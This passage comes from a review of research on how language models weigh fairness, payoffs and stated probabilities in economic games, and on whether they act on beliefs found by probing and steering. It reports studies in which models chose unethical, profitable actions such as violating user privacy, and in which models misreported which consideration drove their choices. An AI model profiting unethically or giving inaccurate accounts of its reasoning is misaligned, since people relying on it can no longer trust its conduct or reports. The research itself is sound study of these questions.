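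The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, resembled people more than the other two did. Liu and colleagues compare this to child development, in which rigid reactions to unfairness gradually give way to weighing costs. But DeepSeek-V3 resembled people less than o3-mini did, even though the version tested came out two months later. The difference seems to be between models that reason and models that don't, but this is tentative because there were only two of each.

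### When the measurement changes the choice

Asking for emotion ratings made people and models punish more, even when splits were only slightly unfair, and made their choices less sensitive to price. Every observer in the main study had to answer the emotion questions, so these questions must account for some of the insensitivity found there.

The human part of this test is fairly convincing. Seventy-six people played five rounds without rating their emotions, ten with ratings and five more without. They punished more once the ratings began, and the increase partly lasted after the ratings stopped. Another 66 people solved sums instead and clicked the answers on an identical grid. Their punishment rate didn't change, so neither practice nor the clicking explains the increase.

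Liu and colleagues take the effect in the language models as a sign that something like an emotional state guides the decision. A simpler possibility is that a model that has just written "−70" tends to give an answer consistent with that rating. Attributing the rating to another observer, as in the test suggested for GPT-4.1's record of decisions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The same game without the emotion ratings

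*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, which introduced a simulation framework called ProSim, used nearly the same game with dollars in place of points. The ProSim study gave it to 104 people and to 104 agents for each of five models. People punished less as the split became more equal and as the price rose. The models behaved in several ways:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were most like people, although they punished very unfair splits even more often.
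- DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate and largely ignored the price.
- Llama-3-8B also punished often, but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness or between low and high prices.
- Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished and was insensitive to both.

Qwen-2.5-7B shows why insensitivity to the price of fairness needs careful interpretation. A model's answers may stay the same as the price changes because it puts fairness above money, or because it gives the same answer to every prompt. Insensitivity to price is evidence that the model prioritizes fairness only if its answers also change with how fair the split is.

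DeepSeek-V3 ignored the price in both studies, which makes that result more credible. GPT-3.5, however, went from punishing more at higher prices to behaving much like people. The ProSim study set the models' randomness to zero, used different personas and described no emotion ratings during the game. The last difference may matter most, because GPT-3.5 reacted more strongly to the rating request than any other observer in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two studies share authors, so even researchers familiar with each other's methods can get opposite results from the same model.

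### When the model itself can profit

The models that punished most severely did not meet the same standard in their own choices. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models in repeated games where the profitable choice was unethical. In one game, the model ran one of two rival companies and could train its product on data that violated users' privacy. If both companies respected privacy, they split the month's new users equally. If only one violated it, that company got 75% of the users. If both did, a scandal cut the total to 60 users, which they also split equally.

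With 100 new users a month, a company that respects privacy gains 50 users instead of 75 if its rival also respects privacy, and 25 instead of 30 if its rival doesn't. The other stories involved honouring a contract to report earnings truthfully and making a cleaning product without harming the environment. Each story had a prisoner's dilemma version and a public goods version. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in some games a low payoff ended the run.

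Backmann and colleagues also ran the games without any moral story. The table gives the average cooperation rate, which in the public goods game is the share of its money that the model contributed.

| Model | Neutral wording | Moral wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
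| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 enforced fairness on others almost regardless of what it cost them, yet here they chose profit most of the time. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but that is unlikely to explain such a reversal. The models' willingness to punish evidently does not come from a general preference for principle over reward.

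Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the run. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also behaved worse when their opponent defected. This second result doesn't isolate the effect of how much a model gives up by behaving well, because a defecting opponent also gives it a reason to retaliate. In the privacy game, for example, good conduct means giving up 5 users if the rival defects, instead of 25. Backmann and colleagues did not vary the profit from misconduct separately, so their results can't show how much money a model would give up to act morally.

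### Giving way to a partner

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder conflict, between a model's own payoff and what its partner wanted. In the game, players looked for food at one of nine locations. Location *x* gave *x*² points, but a predator attack took away 10 points and was more likely at the locations that gave more. Players learned the risk over 120 rounds alone and then played 60 rounds in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices, and the partners shared the doubled result equally.

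The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B with a persona that was averse to risk, neutral or fond of it. Their best-fitting formula is additive:

value of a location = *w* × (closeness to the partner's expected choice) + (1 − *w*) × (own expected payoff)

When *w* is negative, the formula changes so that the player moves away from the partner. The average *w* was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for the agents, and 42% of the agents had a *w* of zero or less. Pairing raised people's earnings by 1.44 points a round and the agents' by 2.44. The bolder partner moved further towards the other in pairs of people, but in pairs of agents the cautious partner did, and generally stood to gain from moving towards riskier locations. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents valued their partners less and compromised more readily when they gained from it.

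The personas could explain much of the second finding. Agents told to avoid risk earned 7.7 points a round alone, while those told to seek it earned 14.7, so the personas gave the risk-avoiding agents a lot to gain by giving way to their partners. The experimenters also ran 100 agents without personas, which earned slightly less in pairs (11.4 points) than alone (11.6). The agents in these pairs differed less to begin with, so they had less to compromise about, but the result shows that the large gain from pairing is not a general feature of Llama-3.3-70B.

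The weight *w* doesn't measure generosity either, because both partners receive the same payoff and a player who ignores the other takes nothing from them. In this game, reward outweighs only a player's wish to accommodate the partner, which is much weaker than a moral objection to cheating them.

### Points that nobody receives

The most obvious explanation for a model's indifference to price is that the money isn't real. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the instructions offered language models tickets for a $30 lottery, as they had offered people, but the models could win nothing. The paper leaves open what a suitable incentive for a model would be. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that models enforce fairness more rigidly because the stakes aren't real.

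This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The payoffs in the privacy game and the food game were just as imaginary, and models pursued them anyway. The people in Liu and colleagues' main study also had very little at stake. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so punishing cost at most 0.09 yuan, yet people still responded to the cost.

Models can respond too strongly to imaginary payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by the same number, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. Cooperation still changed by as much as 0.636 (in Grok), often in opposite directions for different models. People usually react modestly to much larger changes in real money. Much of the models' change came when the payoffs were small, where no person would notice a meaningful difference in stakes.

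This undermines the main advantage of an exchange rate, which is that it doesn't depend on the unit. If changing the unit alters a model's choices, its exchange rate in points may be little help in predicting what it would do with cents. An experimenter would have to repeat the test in several units before treating the rate as a property of the model.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's choices depend on what a reward means as well as on its size. The model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount of tokens. Depending on the version, the prompt adds that the final total will determine extra computing hardware, stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, or a payment of $10 per token to a human recipient. Comparing these with a version without the added description isolates the description's effect. Testing the effect of a real reward would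 require actual hardware or dollars, delivered in a way the model had reason to expect.

### Wording and personas

Across the nine models that Backmann and colleagues tested, average cooperation rose from 17% with neutral wording to 41% with a moral story. Rephrasing a story without changing its moral content had much less effect. In a test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, three paraphrases of each of two prompts changed the cooperation rate by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The models seem to have responded to the meaning of the situation rather than to particular phrases, though two models and two prompts are limited evidence.

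*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a costly sanction to a public goods game and varied only its name, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. Adding the sanction slightly reduced contributions, and the study attributes the fall to the sanction's cost because it did not depend on the name. The loaded word "punishment" therefore probably does not drive models' behaviour in games of this kind. Telling a model that a split is unfair, as Lei and colleagues' prompts did, is a stronger hint and could still plausibly influence its choices.

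Personas have less consistent effects. When Liu and colleagues reran their four models without personas, the models' choices were less like people's. In the food game, personas created most of the differences between agents. *Artificial Effort* (2026), a study of how well models solve puzzles, proposes a way to examine personas and imaginary money together. It varies both whether a model is told to act as a human and whether it is promised payment. If the promise improves performance only in models told to act as a human, those models are probably imitating how people react to money.

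### A rule for judging others

Developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, so Liu and colleagues suggest that punishing unfairness may simply look like the right answer. This explanation fits the sudden jump at 16:14 well, since an observer applying a rule needs to know only whether the split is equal.

Backmann and colleagues' stories also make the approved answer obvious, yet the DeepSeek models rejected it most of the time, which is a problem for the explanation. The approved answer may be clearer when a model judges a stranger than when it runs a company, where maximizing profit is also part of the role. A proper test of the explanation would give the same model both kinds of game before and after the relevant training.

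Punishment may not even express a concern for fairness. In the public goods game with the renamed sanctions, models paid to punish the players who had contributed more, and they did so from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate against. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and that contributions fell furthest for the models that spent most on it. Two small Qwen3 models never bought any. Using spending on punishment to measure concern for fairness would therefore rank these models in almost the reverse order.

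### Newer models

The clearest test of whether models in use in 2026 will pay to benefit others comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026). Agents chose between a cheap action and a costly one, called a query, that benefited the whole group. The experimenters varied the cost of a query and the share of its benefit that went to the agent. Below a certain share, a query left the agent worse off but still benefited the group.

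Anthropic's Fable made the query in 97.9% of the decisions where querying was a private loss, and its Opus did so in 46.3%. Both correctly answered every question about which action paid more, so they understood the payoffs. A higher cost had no clear effect on Fable's choices in this experiment (a difference of 1.8 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero), though cost strongly affected them elsewhere in the study. This is better evidence of a willingness to pay than the punishment games provide, because the money benefits others rather than only hurting someone. But the large gap between two models from one company again rules out a general statement about language models.

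*MemeEconomy* (2026) shows how a study of this conflict can go wrong when the reward is uncertain. Its agents chose memes to earn points called karma in a simulated market, and they became more willing to choose harmful memes under economic pressure. Harmful memes had a lower expected payoff in every event, and agents who avoided them tended to earn higher returns (a correlation of 0.37). The agents apparently assumed from the outset that harmful memes would earn more, and an observer could mistake the effect of this false credence for greed that outweighed their scruples.

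The pressure also affected what the agents said about harm. When they judged 92 of the memes outside the market, they called 81 harmful. Under pressure in the market, they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes. A researcher who measured the agents' normative beliefs during the game and then estimated a weight for them would miss this influence of reward, because reward would already have changed those beliefs.

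## Whether language models combine stated probabilities with stakes

The agents in the meme market went wrong partly because they misjudged which memes would earn the most, which is an error of credence. Researchers can try to measure a language model's credence by asking it for a probability, and can then check whether its choices follow from that probability and the payoffs.

In these studies, "belief" again means credence, and "reward" means the payoff at stake in the current decision. In the basic design, the researcher first gives a model some evidence and asks how probable an event is. In a fresh conversation, she presents the same evidence along with a choice and its payoffs. She then repeats the choice with different payoffs, changing nothing else. Because the evidence is the same, the model's credence should stay the same, and its choice should switch only if the new payoffs make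 another option better given that credence.

Asking people for a belief can change what they do next. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model that keeps no memory between conversations by asking for the belief and the decision in separate conversations.

### One patient and four costs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models whether to screen patients for chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no hypertension, diabetes or history of cardiovascular disease. A model might give him a 15% chance of having the disease. The prompt adds that failing to screen someone who has it is *r* times as bad as screening someone who doesn't.

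If needless screening costs 1, screening this man has an expected cost of 0.85 × 1 and not screening him has an expected cost of 0.15 × *r*. The two are equal when his probability is at the threshold

*p*\* = cost of needless screening / (cost of needless screening + cost of a missed case)

| Cost of a missed case | Threshold for screening | Expected cost of screening | Expected cost of not screening | Better choice |
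|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.85 | 0.30 | Don't screen |
| 4 | 20% | 0.85 | 0.60 | Don't screen |
| 9 | 10% | 0.85 | 1.35 | Screen |
| 19 | 5% | 0.85 | 2.85 | Screen |

The model's credence is 15% in every row, but screening becomes the right choice once a missed case is more than about 5.7 times as bad as needless screening.

Taking logarithms gives the same kind of sum as in the experiments with dots. The model should screen when

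ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + ln[cost of a missed case / cost of needless screening] > 0

The belief weight again multiplies the first term, and the reward weight multiplies the second. Both are 1 for an ideal decision-maker. A model with a belief weight of 1 and a reward weight of one half would treat a cost ratio of 9 as if it were 3. Its threshold would be 25% instead of 10%, so it would wrongly leave this man unscreened.

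### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely the event was, and one asked for a decision without mentioning stakes. The other twelve used the four thresholds in the table, each in three versions. One stated the threshold outright, another gave the ratio of costs, and the third offered a bet that gained *r* points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if he didn't. The three versions are the same decision for anyone who only wants the best expected result.

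The cases included 500 patients and 500 positions from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. Another 500 came from social science experiments, where the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

The researchers assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model states varies randomly around *z*, and for each yes-or-no decision *j*

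ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = *α*_j + *β*_j × ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

where *β*_j is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. After fitting the formula to some of the cases, they took new ones, inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, neither prediction would work.

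For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ranked two cases with different answers about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

Another version of the formula is more relevant to the weights, because it uses one rule for every description of the stakes:

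ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = *α* + *β* × {ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)] − ln[*τ* / (1 − *τ*)]}

Here *τ* is the threshold that the stakes imply. Since *τ* = 1 / (*r* + 1), the last term becomes + ln *r*, so the formula gives the belief and the stakes the same weight, *β*. For the most capable models, the formula still predicted well (an *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8) when the researchers tested it on a description of the stakes or a subject area that they had left out of the fitting.

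Equal weights therefore describe those models well, but a formula that assumes equal weights cannot show that they are exactly right. The thresholds that Smolin and Wilder fitted separately to each prompt are a better check. Suppose a model's fitted threshold is 10% where the stakes imply 5%, and 25% where they imply 33.3%. In log odds, the fitted thresholds are 1.10 apart and the implied ones are 2.25 apart, so the model's reward weight is about half its belief weight.

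The paper plots these thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the values implied by the stakes, and its thresholds hardly changed with the wording. The thresholds of Qwen3 32B, and especially the small Gemma 3 4B, were further off and depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act when equivalent stakes were described as costs, which could be a form of risk aversion. In all these prompts a missed case was worse than a false alarm, so the results don't show how the models behave when a false alarm is worse.

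### Credences that move with the stakes

A model can also decide wrongly because the stakes change its probability estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separated this error from a failure to apply the payoffs. They tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from 20 public datasets in subjects such as finance, medicine and education. The costs ranged from a false alarm being ten times as bad as a missed case to the reverse, and they described each pair of costs in eight ways.

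For each case, the researchers averaged five probabilities that the model gave when no decision was mentioned. Then, in a new conversation, they asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger ones, but the smaller ones still made many errors.

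Mentioning payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities in immediate answers by 16 to 24 percentage points, after adjusting for random variation between repeated answers.

Such shifts would distort any estimate of the weights. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of disease at 20%, but raises this to 40% when told that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It then combines the 40% with the costs correctly, so both of its weights are 1. A researcher who used the original 20% would estimate a reward weight of 1.43 and conclude that the model overweights the stakes. The actual error is in its credence, which shouldn't depend on the stakes.

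### What a stated probability leaves out

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), asked whether a model's stated probability contains everything about a case that influences its choice. The researchers derived two conditions that must hold if a model acts, at least approximately, on the probability it states. "Approximately" covers a wide range of behaviour, including the logistic choice rule and a reluctance to depart from some default action. They did not vary the payoffs or assume anything about the models' preferences.

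One condition is sufficiency, which means that once we know the stated probability, the model's choice should add no information about the true state. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 18 have it, and rules it out in 60, of whom 12 have it. The disease rate is 45% among those it diagnosed and 20% among the rest, so its choices reflect some difference between the patients that the stated probability doesn't capture.

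The other condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are better when the disease is present. The researchers proved that if both conditions hold, nothing in the data can distinguish the model from a near-rational agent who holds the beliefs the model reports. This doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated liar could also meet both conditions.

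GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout completed four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability networks that a paediatric specialist had built. Each task had 200 cases, and for each case a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. Nine clearly satisfied monotonicity, six neither clearly satisfied nor violated it, and one (Llama on fever) violated it.

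Most failures of sufficiency were small, however. The researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's choice as a second predictor. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama but only 5% or 6% for the other three models. The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations.

A model can fail this test without hiding its beliefs. If it believes the probability is 27% for one patient and 33% for another, it may round both to 30% when asked. Its choices can still reflect the difference, and so contain information that its stated probabilities don't. Random variation between answers has the same effect. A stated probability is therefore better treated as a slightly noisy measurement of belief than as the belief itself.

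Smolin and Wilder's results support this interpretation. For their best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. When they inferred the belief from every answer, the capable models' choices revealed little more about the true state.

A model may also act sensibly on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If it gives a test a one in three chance of coming back abnormal, and puts the patient's risk at 40% after an abnormal result and 10% after a normal one, it should put the risk before the test at 20%. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues found that models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did. The models that did well on the tests of choice were not reliably better at following the rule.

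### Overconfidence and risk aversion

Acting on a belief doesn't help if the belief is badly wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row. According to the prompt, each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. With the results of its earlier contracts available, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept.

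The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

Low profits could come from poor probability estimates or from poor use of them. To distinguish these, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time, then found the probability threshold in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. But every model overestimated its chances, and continued to do so after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided approximately rationally, given estimates that were too high.

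Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 stayed about as confident as before and roughly broke even.

The thresholds also show how a model values gains and losses. Someone who cares only about expected money accepts any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. If a model with no money yet requires 70%, then at that probability accepting must be worth the same to it as declining:

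0.7 × *u*(1) + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = *u*(0)

With *u*(0) set to 0 and *u*(1) set to 1, *u*(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

The evidence that the models decided rationally is weaker than it looks. Barkan and colleagues cite as evidence that these utilities always rise with money, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. A threshold also fits easily when a model accepts nearly every contract. Most importantly, the stakes were always a gain or loss of $1, so a model that required a stated probability of at least 70% regardless of the stakes would also have passed.

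Overconfidence and risk aversion can also cancel out. A model that states 70% when its real chance is 50%, and accepts contracts only when it states 70% or more, behaves like one that is accurate and indifferent to risk. Correcting only its overconfidence would make it turn down contracts worth taking.

### Misreporting what mattered

Models may be able to state their probabilities fairly well, but Freedman and Toni (2026) found in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* that models often can't report how much each consideration influenced them. In one task, the researchers gave a model two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model chose one, then named the attribute that had mattered most. The "beliefs" in the title are priorities among such attributes, so they are closer to weights than to credences.

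Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic formula to the choices of four families of models, each in two settings:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = *β*₀ + Σ *β*_f × (A's rating on *f* − B's rating on *f*)

Each product in the sum shows how strongly attribute *f* favours one option. Across drugs, public policies and software, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices. The attribute the model named contributed most to the formula's prediction only 61.0% of the time.

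The second figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. The formula's main driver is the attribute that most favours the option it predicts. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its main driver favours the option the model rejected, so a model that names an attribute favouring its own choice cannot match it. If models always name such an attribute, they agree with the formula in about 76% of the cases where it predicts their choice correctly. Some of the remaining disagreements are in cases where the leading attributes are nearly tied. When Freedman and Toni compared named attributes with the main drivers of the options the models chose, disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the leading attributes were closest and 11% in the quarter where one attribute led most clearly.

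Some models, however, got their reasons wrong. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred from the formula, the researchers removed each in turn from the description. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one. As with the physicians who rated their own priorities, a model's account of its weights can't replace estimating them from its choices, even if its stated probabilities are reliable.

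### Training models to apply the stakes

The small models whose decisions contradicted their own probabilities improved a great deal with training. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned them on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the decision that followed from it. They never used the true outcomes as targets, so the training taught the models to act on their beliefs but not to form better ones. Some models learned to answer briefly and others to write out the calculation.

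With short answers, contradictory decisions became less common in all six models. The improvement carried over almost completely to subjects left out of the training, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. When the training excluded a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of decisions in that class were still wrong.

Writing out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, where three of the models got fewer than 2% of their decisions wrong. But on an unfamiliar kind of description, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason step by step. This suggests that the models had partly learned to recognize particular wordings, not just a general rule for using costs.

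Short-answer training also reduced the shifts in credence to between 2 and 12 percentage points. Here, describing the payoffs in new ways made almost no difference, but new subjects doubled or tripled the shifts. Keeping a belief steady and applying the stakes therefore seem to be somewhat separate skills.

The researchers then removed one or both costs from half the prompts and inserted an irrelevant detail, such as how long an intervention takes. A probability alone doesn't determine a decision, so the model should have identified what was missing and declined to choose. Untrained models that answered immediately identified the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of all prompts. After short-answer training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% and the others in at least 93%.

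A model can get a perfect score for coherence even if its beliefs are inaccurate. For example, it could estimate a 5% chance of disease for a patient whose actual chance is 50%, and leave him unscreened at every threshold above 5%.

### Are stated probabilities beliefs?

Some critics would say that this whole line of research mistakenly treats the probabilities a language model states as beliefs. On this view, a language model produces text that is likely to follow the prompt, so when someone asks for a probability, it produces the sort of number that usually follows such a question.

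Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the critics confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and keeping track of the truth helped them do so. Predicting text may likewise be easier for a system that keeps track of what is true. This makes it possible that language models have beliefs, but doesn't show that they do. To decide whether a model has beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for its internal representations: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The experiments on stakes mainly test use, and they do so from the outside, by checking whether a model's stated probabilities guide its choices.

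A model might pass such a test without calculating anything like expected utility. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes even human decisions as "predictive pattern completion", in which the brain samples a likely continuation of what came before, as a language model does. A sufficiently flexible system of this kind could learn any relationship between situations and choices, including the one a utility formula describes. For example, a model might screen the 70-year-old man at a cost ratio of 9 but not at 4 because doctors in its training text order more tests when a missed disease would be serious. The formula would fit the model's choices perfectly, even though the model had never multiplied a probability by a cost.

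The usual answer is to accept this and claim only that the model behaves as if it had beliefs. Wilder, who co-wrote three of the five studies of models' choices, defends this position on his blog using two ideas that don't depend on what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a fairly rational agent that has them. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone with sufficiently coherent preferences chooses as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities, which we can call that person's beliefs.

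Pattern completion is a theory of how behaviour comes about, so it doesn't compete with beliefs if beliefs are a way of predicting behaviour. Leibo and colleagues apply their theory to people as well, so it can't be a reason to deny beliefs to language models alone. They also say that a theory should be judged only by its usefulness, which is close to Wilder's position.

The claim that a model acts as if it has beliefs has content only if it rules something out, because, as Wilder admits, one can explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to an agent. Varying the stakes tests the claim well, since one credence has to explain a model's choices at every cost ratio, however the prompt describes the costs. GPT-5.6 Terra came fairly close to meeting this requirement, while the untrained small models often failed it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic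 could accept all their results and still refuse to use the word "belief". The as-if sense is enough for estimating a belief weight, though, because the weights that researchers fit to people's choices don't depend on what is going on inside those people's heads either.

It is less clear whether the weight describes a belief of the model or of one line of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce different beliefs about the same patient.

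Asking about probabilities and choices in separate conversations stops one answer from influencing the other, but the copy that makes the decision may have a different belief from the copy that stated the probability. When Smolin and Wilder used answers that followed the same line of reasoning, their predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially. Some of the apparent mismatch between a model's beliefs and its choices may therefore be disagreement between copies.

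## Whether language-model agents act on the beliefs found inside them

A model's stated probability is a noisy measurement of its belief, so some researchers look for the belief in the network's internal calculations. They can then check whether the model's choices follow from the belief they find, and alter that belief to see whether the choices change.

"Belief" again means credence, for example about an opponent's next move. "Reward" means the payoff at stake in the current decision, except where it refers to the signal researchers use to train a model.

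### Reading and changing a belief

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small formula that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to find out what models believed about an opponent who chose between two moves with fixed probabilities. With two moves, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and converts the result into the probability of the first move using the same formula as the logistic choice rule.

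The researchers simulated 4,000 games in which they knew the opponent's true probabilities, and recorded the language model's activations just before it chose its move. Without changing the language model, they trained the probe on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose the probe's settings, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Researchers can also use the probe's weights to change the belief, which is called steering. Suppose the score is −0.85, which gives a probability of 0.30. Adding a suitable multiple of the weights to the activations can raise the score to 0.85 and the probability to 0.70 without changing the prompt.

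Steering can reveal causes that a fitted weight cannot. Suppose a model states higher probabilities of disease for older patients and also screens them more often. A formula fitted to its answers would give belief a large weight, even if age drove the decision directly and the probability played no part. Steering changes the activations but not the patient's age, so if the model then screens more often, the change in activations caused it. However, that change might affect more than the belief, for example by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

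### Amplifying the rejected answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on questions with two competing answers. In one task, for example, they told the model that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked. The correct answer is Paris, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false claim. In the other task, the model had to decide which of two people or things a pronoun referred to.

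The researchers treated the internal representations of "Paris" and "London" as competing beliefs. To measure them, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run, where the model completed a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the completion mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations. They defined a belief's dominance as the share of places they checked, across layers and words, where it was present.

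The researchers then strengthened the answer the model had rejected. They took activations that contained only that answer and added them at regular intervals while the model reasoned, stopping just before it gave its final answer. An intervention counted as a success if it moved the model's relative score for the two answers in the intended direction. If the interventions had no systematic effect, about 50% would succeed by chance.

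| Answer amplified | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to a factual question | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| True answer to a factual question | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Implausible reading of a pronoun | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Plausible reading of a pronoun | 73.5% | 71.4% |

All eight rates are well above 50%, which is good evidence that these activations affect the answer. But the rates don't measure how often the decision switched. If a model strongly favoured London and came to favour it slightly less, that would count as a success, even though the model would still answer "London".

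The measure probably also captures something other than belief. When a prompt merely mentioned the false answer, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, the median lead of the true answer fell from 0.45 to 0.34 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.49 in Llama, even though such a sentence is no evidence about Afghanistan. Asserting the false answer lowered the lead much further, to −0.35 in Gemma and 0.21 in Llama, so the measure doesn't just reflect which words appeared. Still, the researchers may have partly amplified the prominence of a word rather than a belief that it was the right answer.

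Nothing was at stake in these questions, so the experiment can't show whether belief outweighs reward.

### Best responses to a probed belief

Sobotka and colleagues used games with payoffs. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and the prompt listed the payoffs and every earlier move. For each game, the researchers calculated which action would earn the most on average if the probed belief were correct, then compared that action's payoff with what the model's own choices would earn.

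For example, in the game from the discussion of experience-weighted attraction, Top earns 4 points against Left and 2 against Right, while Bottom earns 0 and 6. If the probe measures a 30% credence in Left, Top is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6 points and Bottom is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. A model that chooses Bottom only 60% of the time would average 3.56 points, which is 0.64 points a round less than if it always acted on its belief by choosing Bottom.

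The models would have earned more in about 95% of games by always choosing the best response to their probed beliefs. That percentage alone is a poor measure of how badly they played, because even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would earn slightly less than one that always chose it. The size of the loss is a better measure. Llama's choices earned only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, while best responses to its probed beliefs would have earned about 97.5%.

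Not all of this loss comes from failing to act on a belief. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. For example, in the game they print, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A has failed to use the payoff table, whatever it believes about the opponent. A separate analysis of the games in which the best action depends on the opponent would show how much of the loss involves belief.

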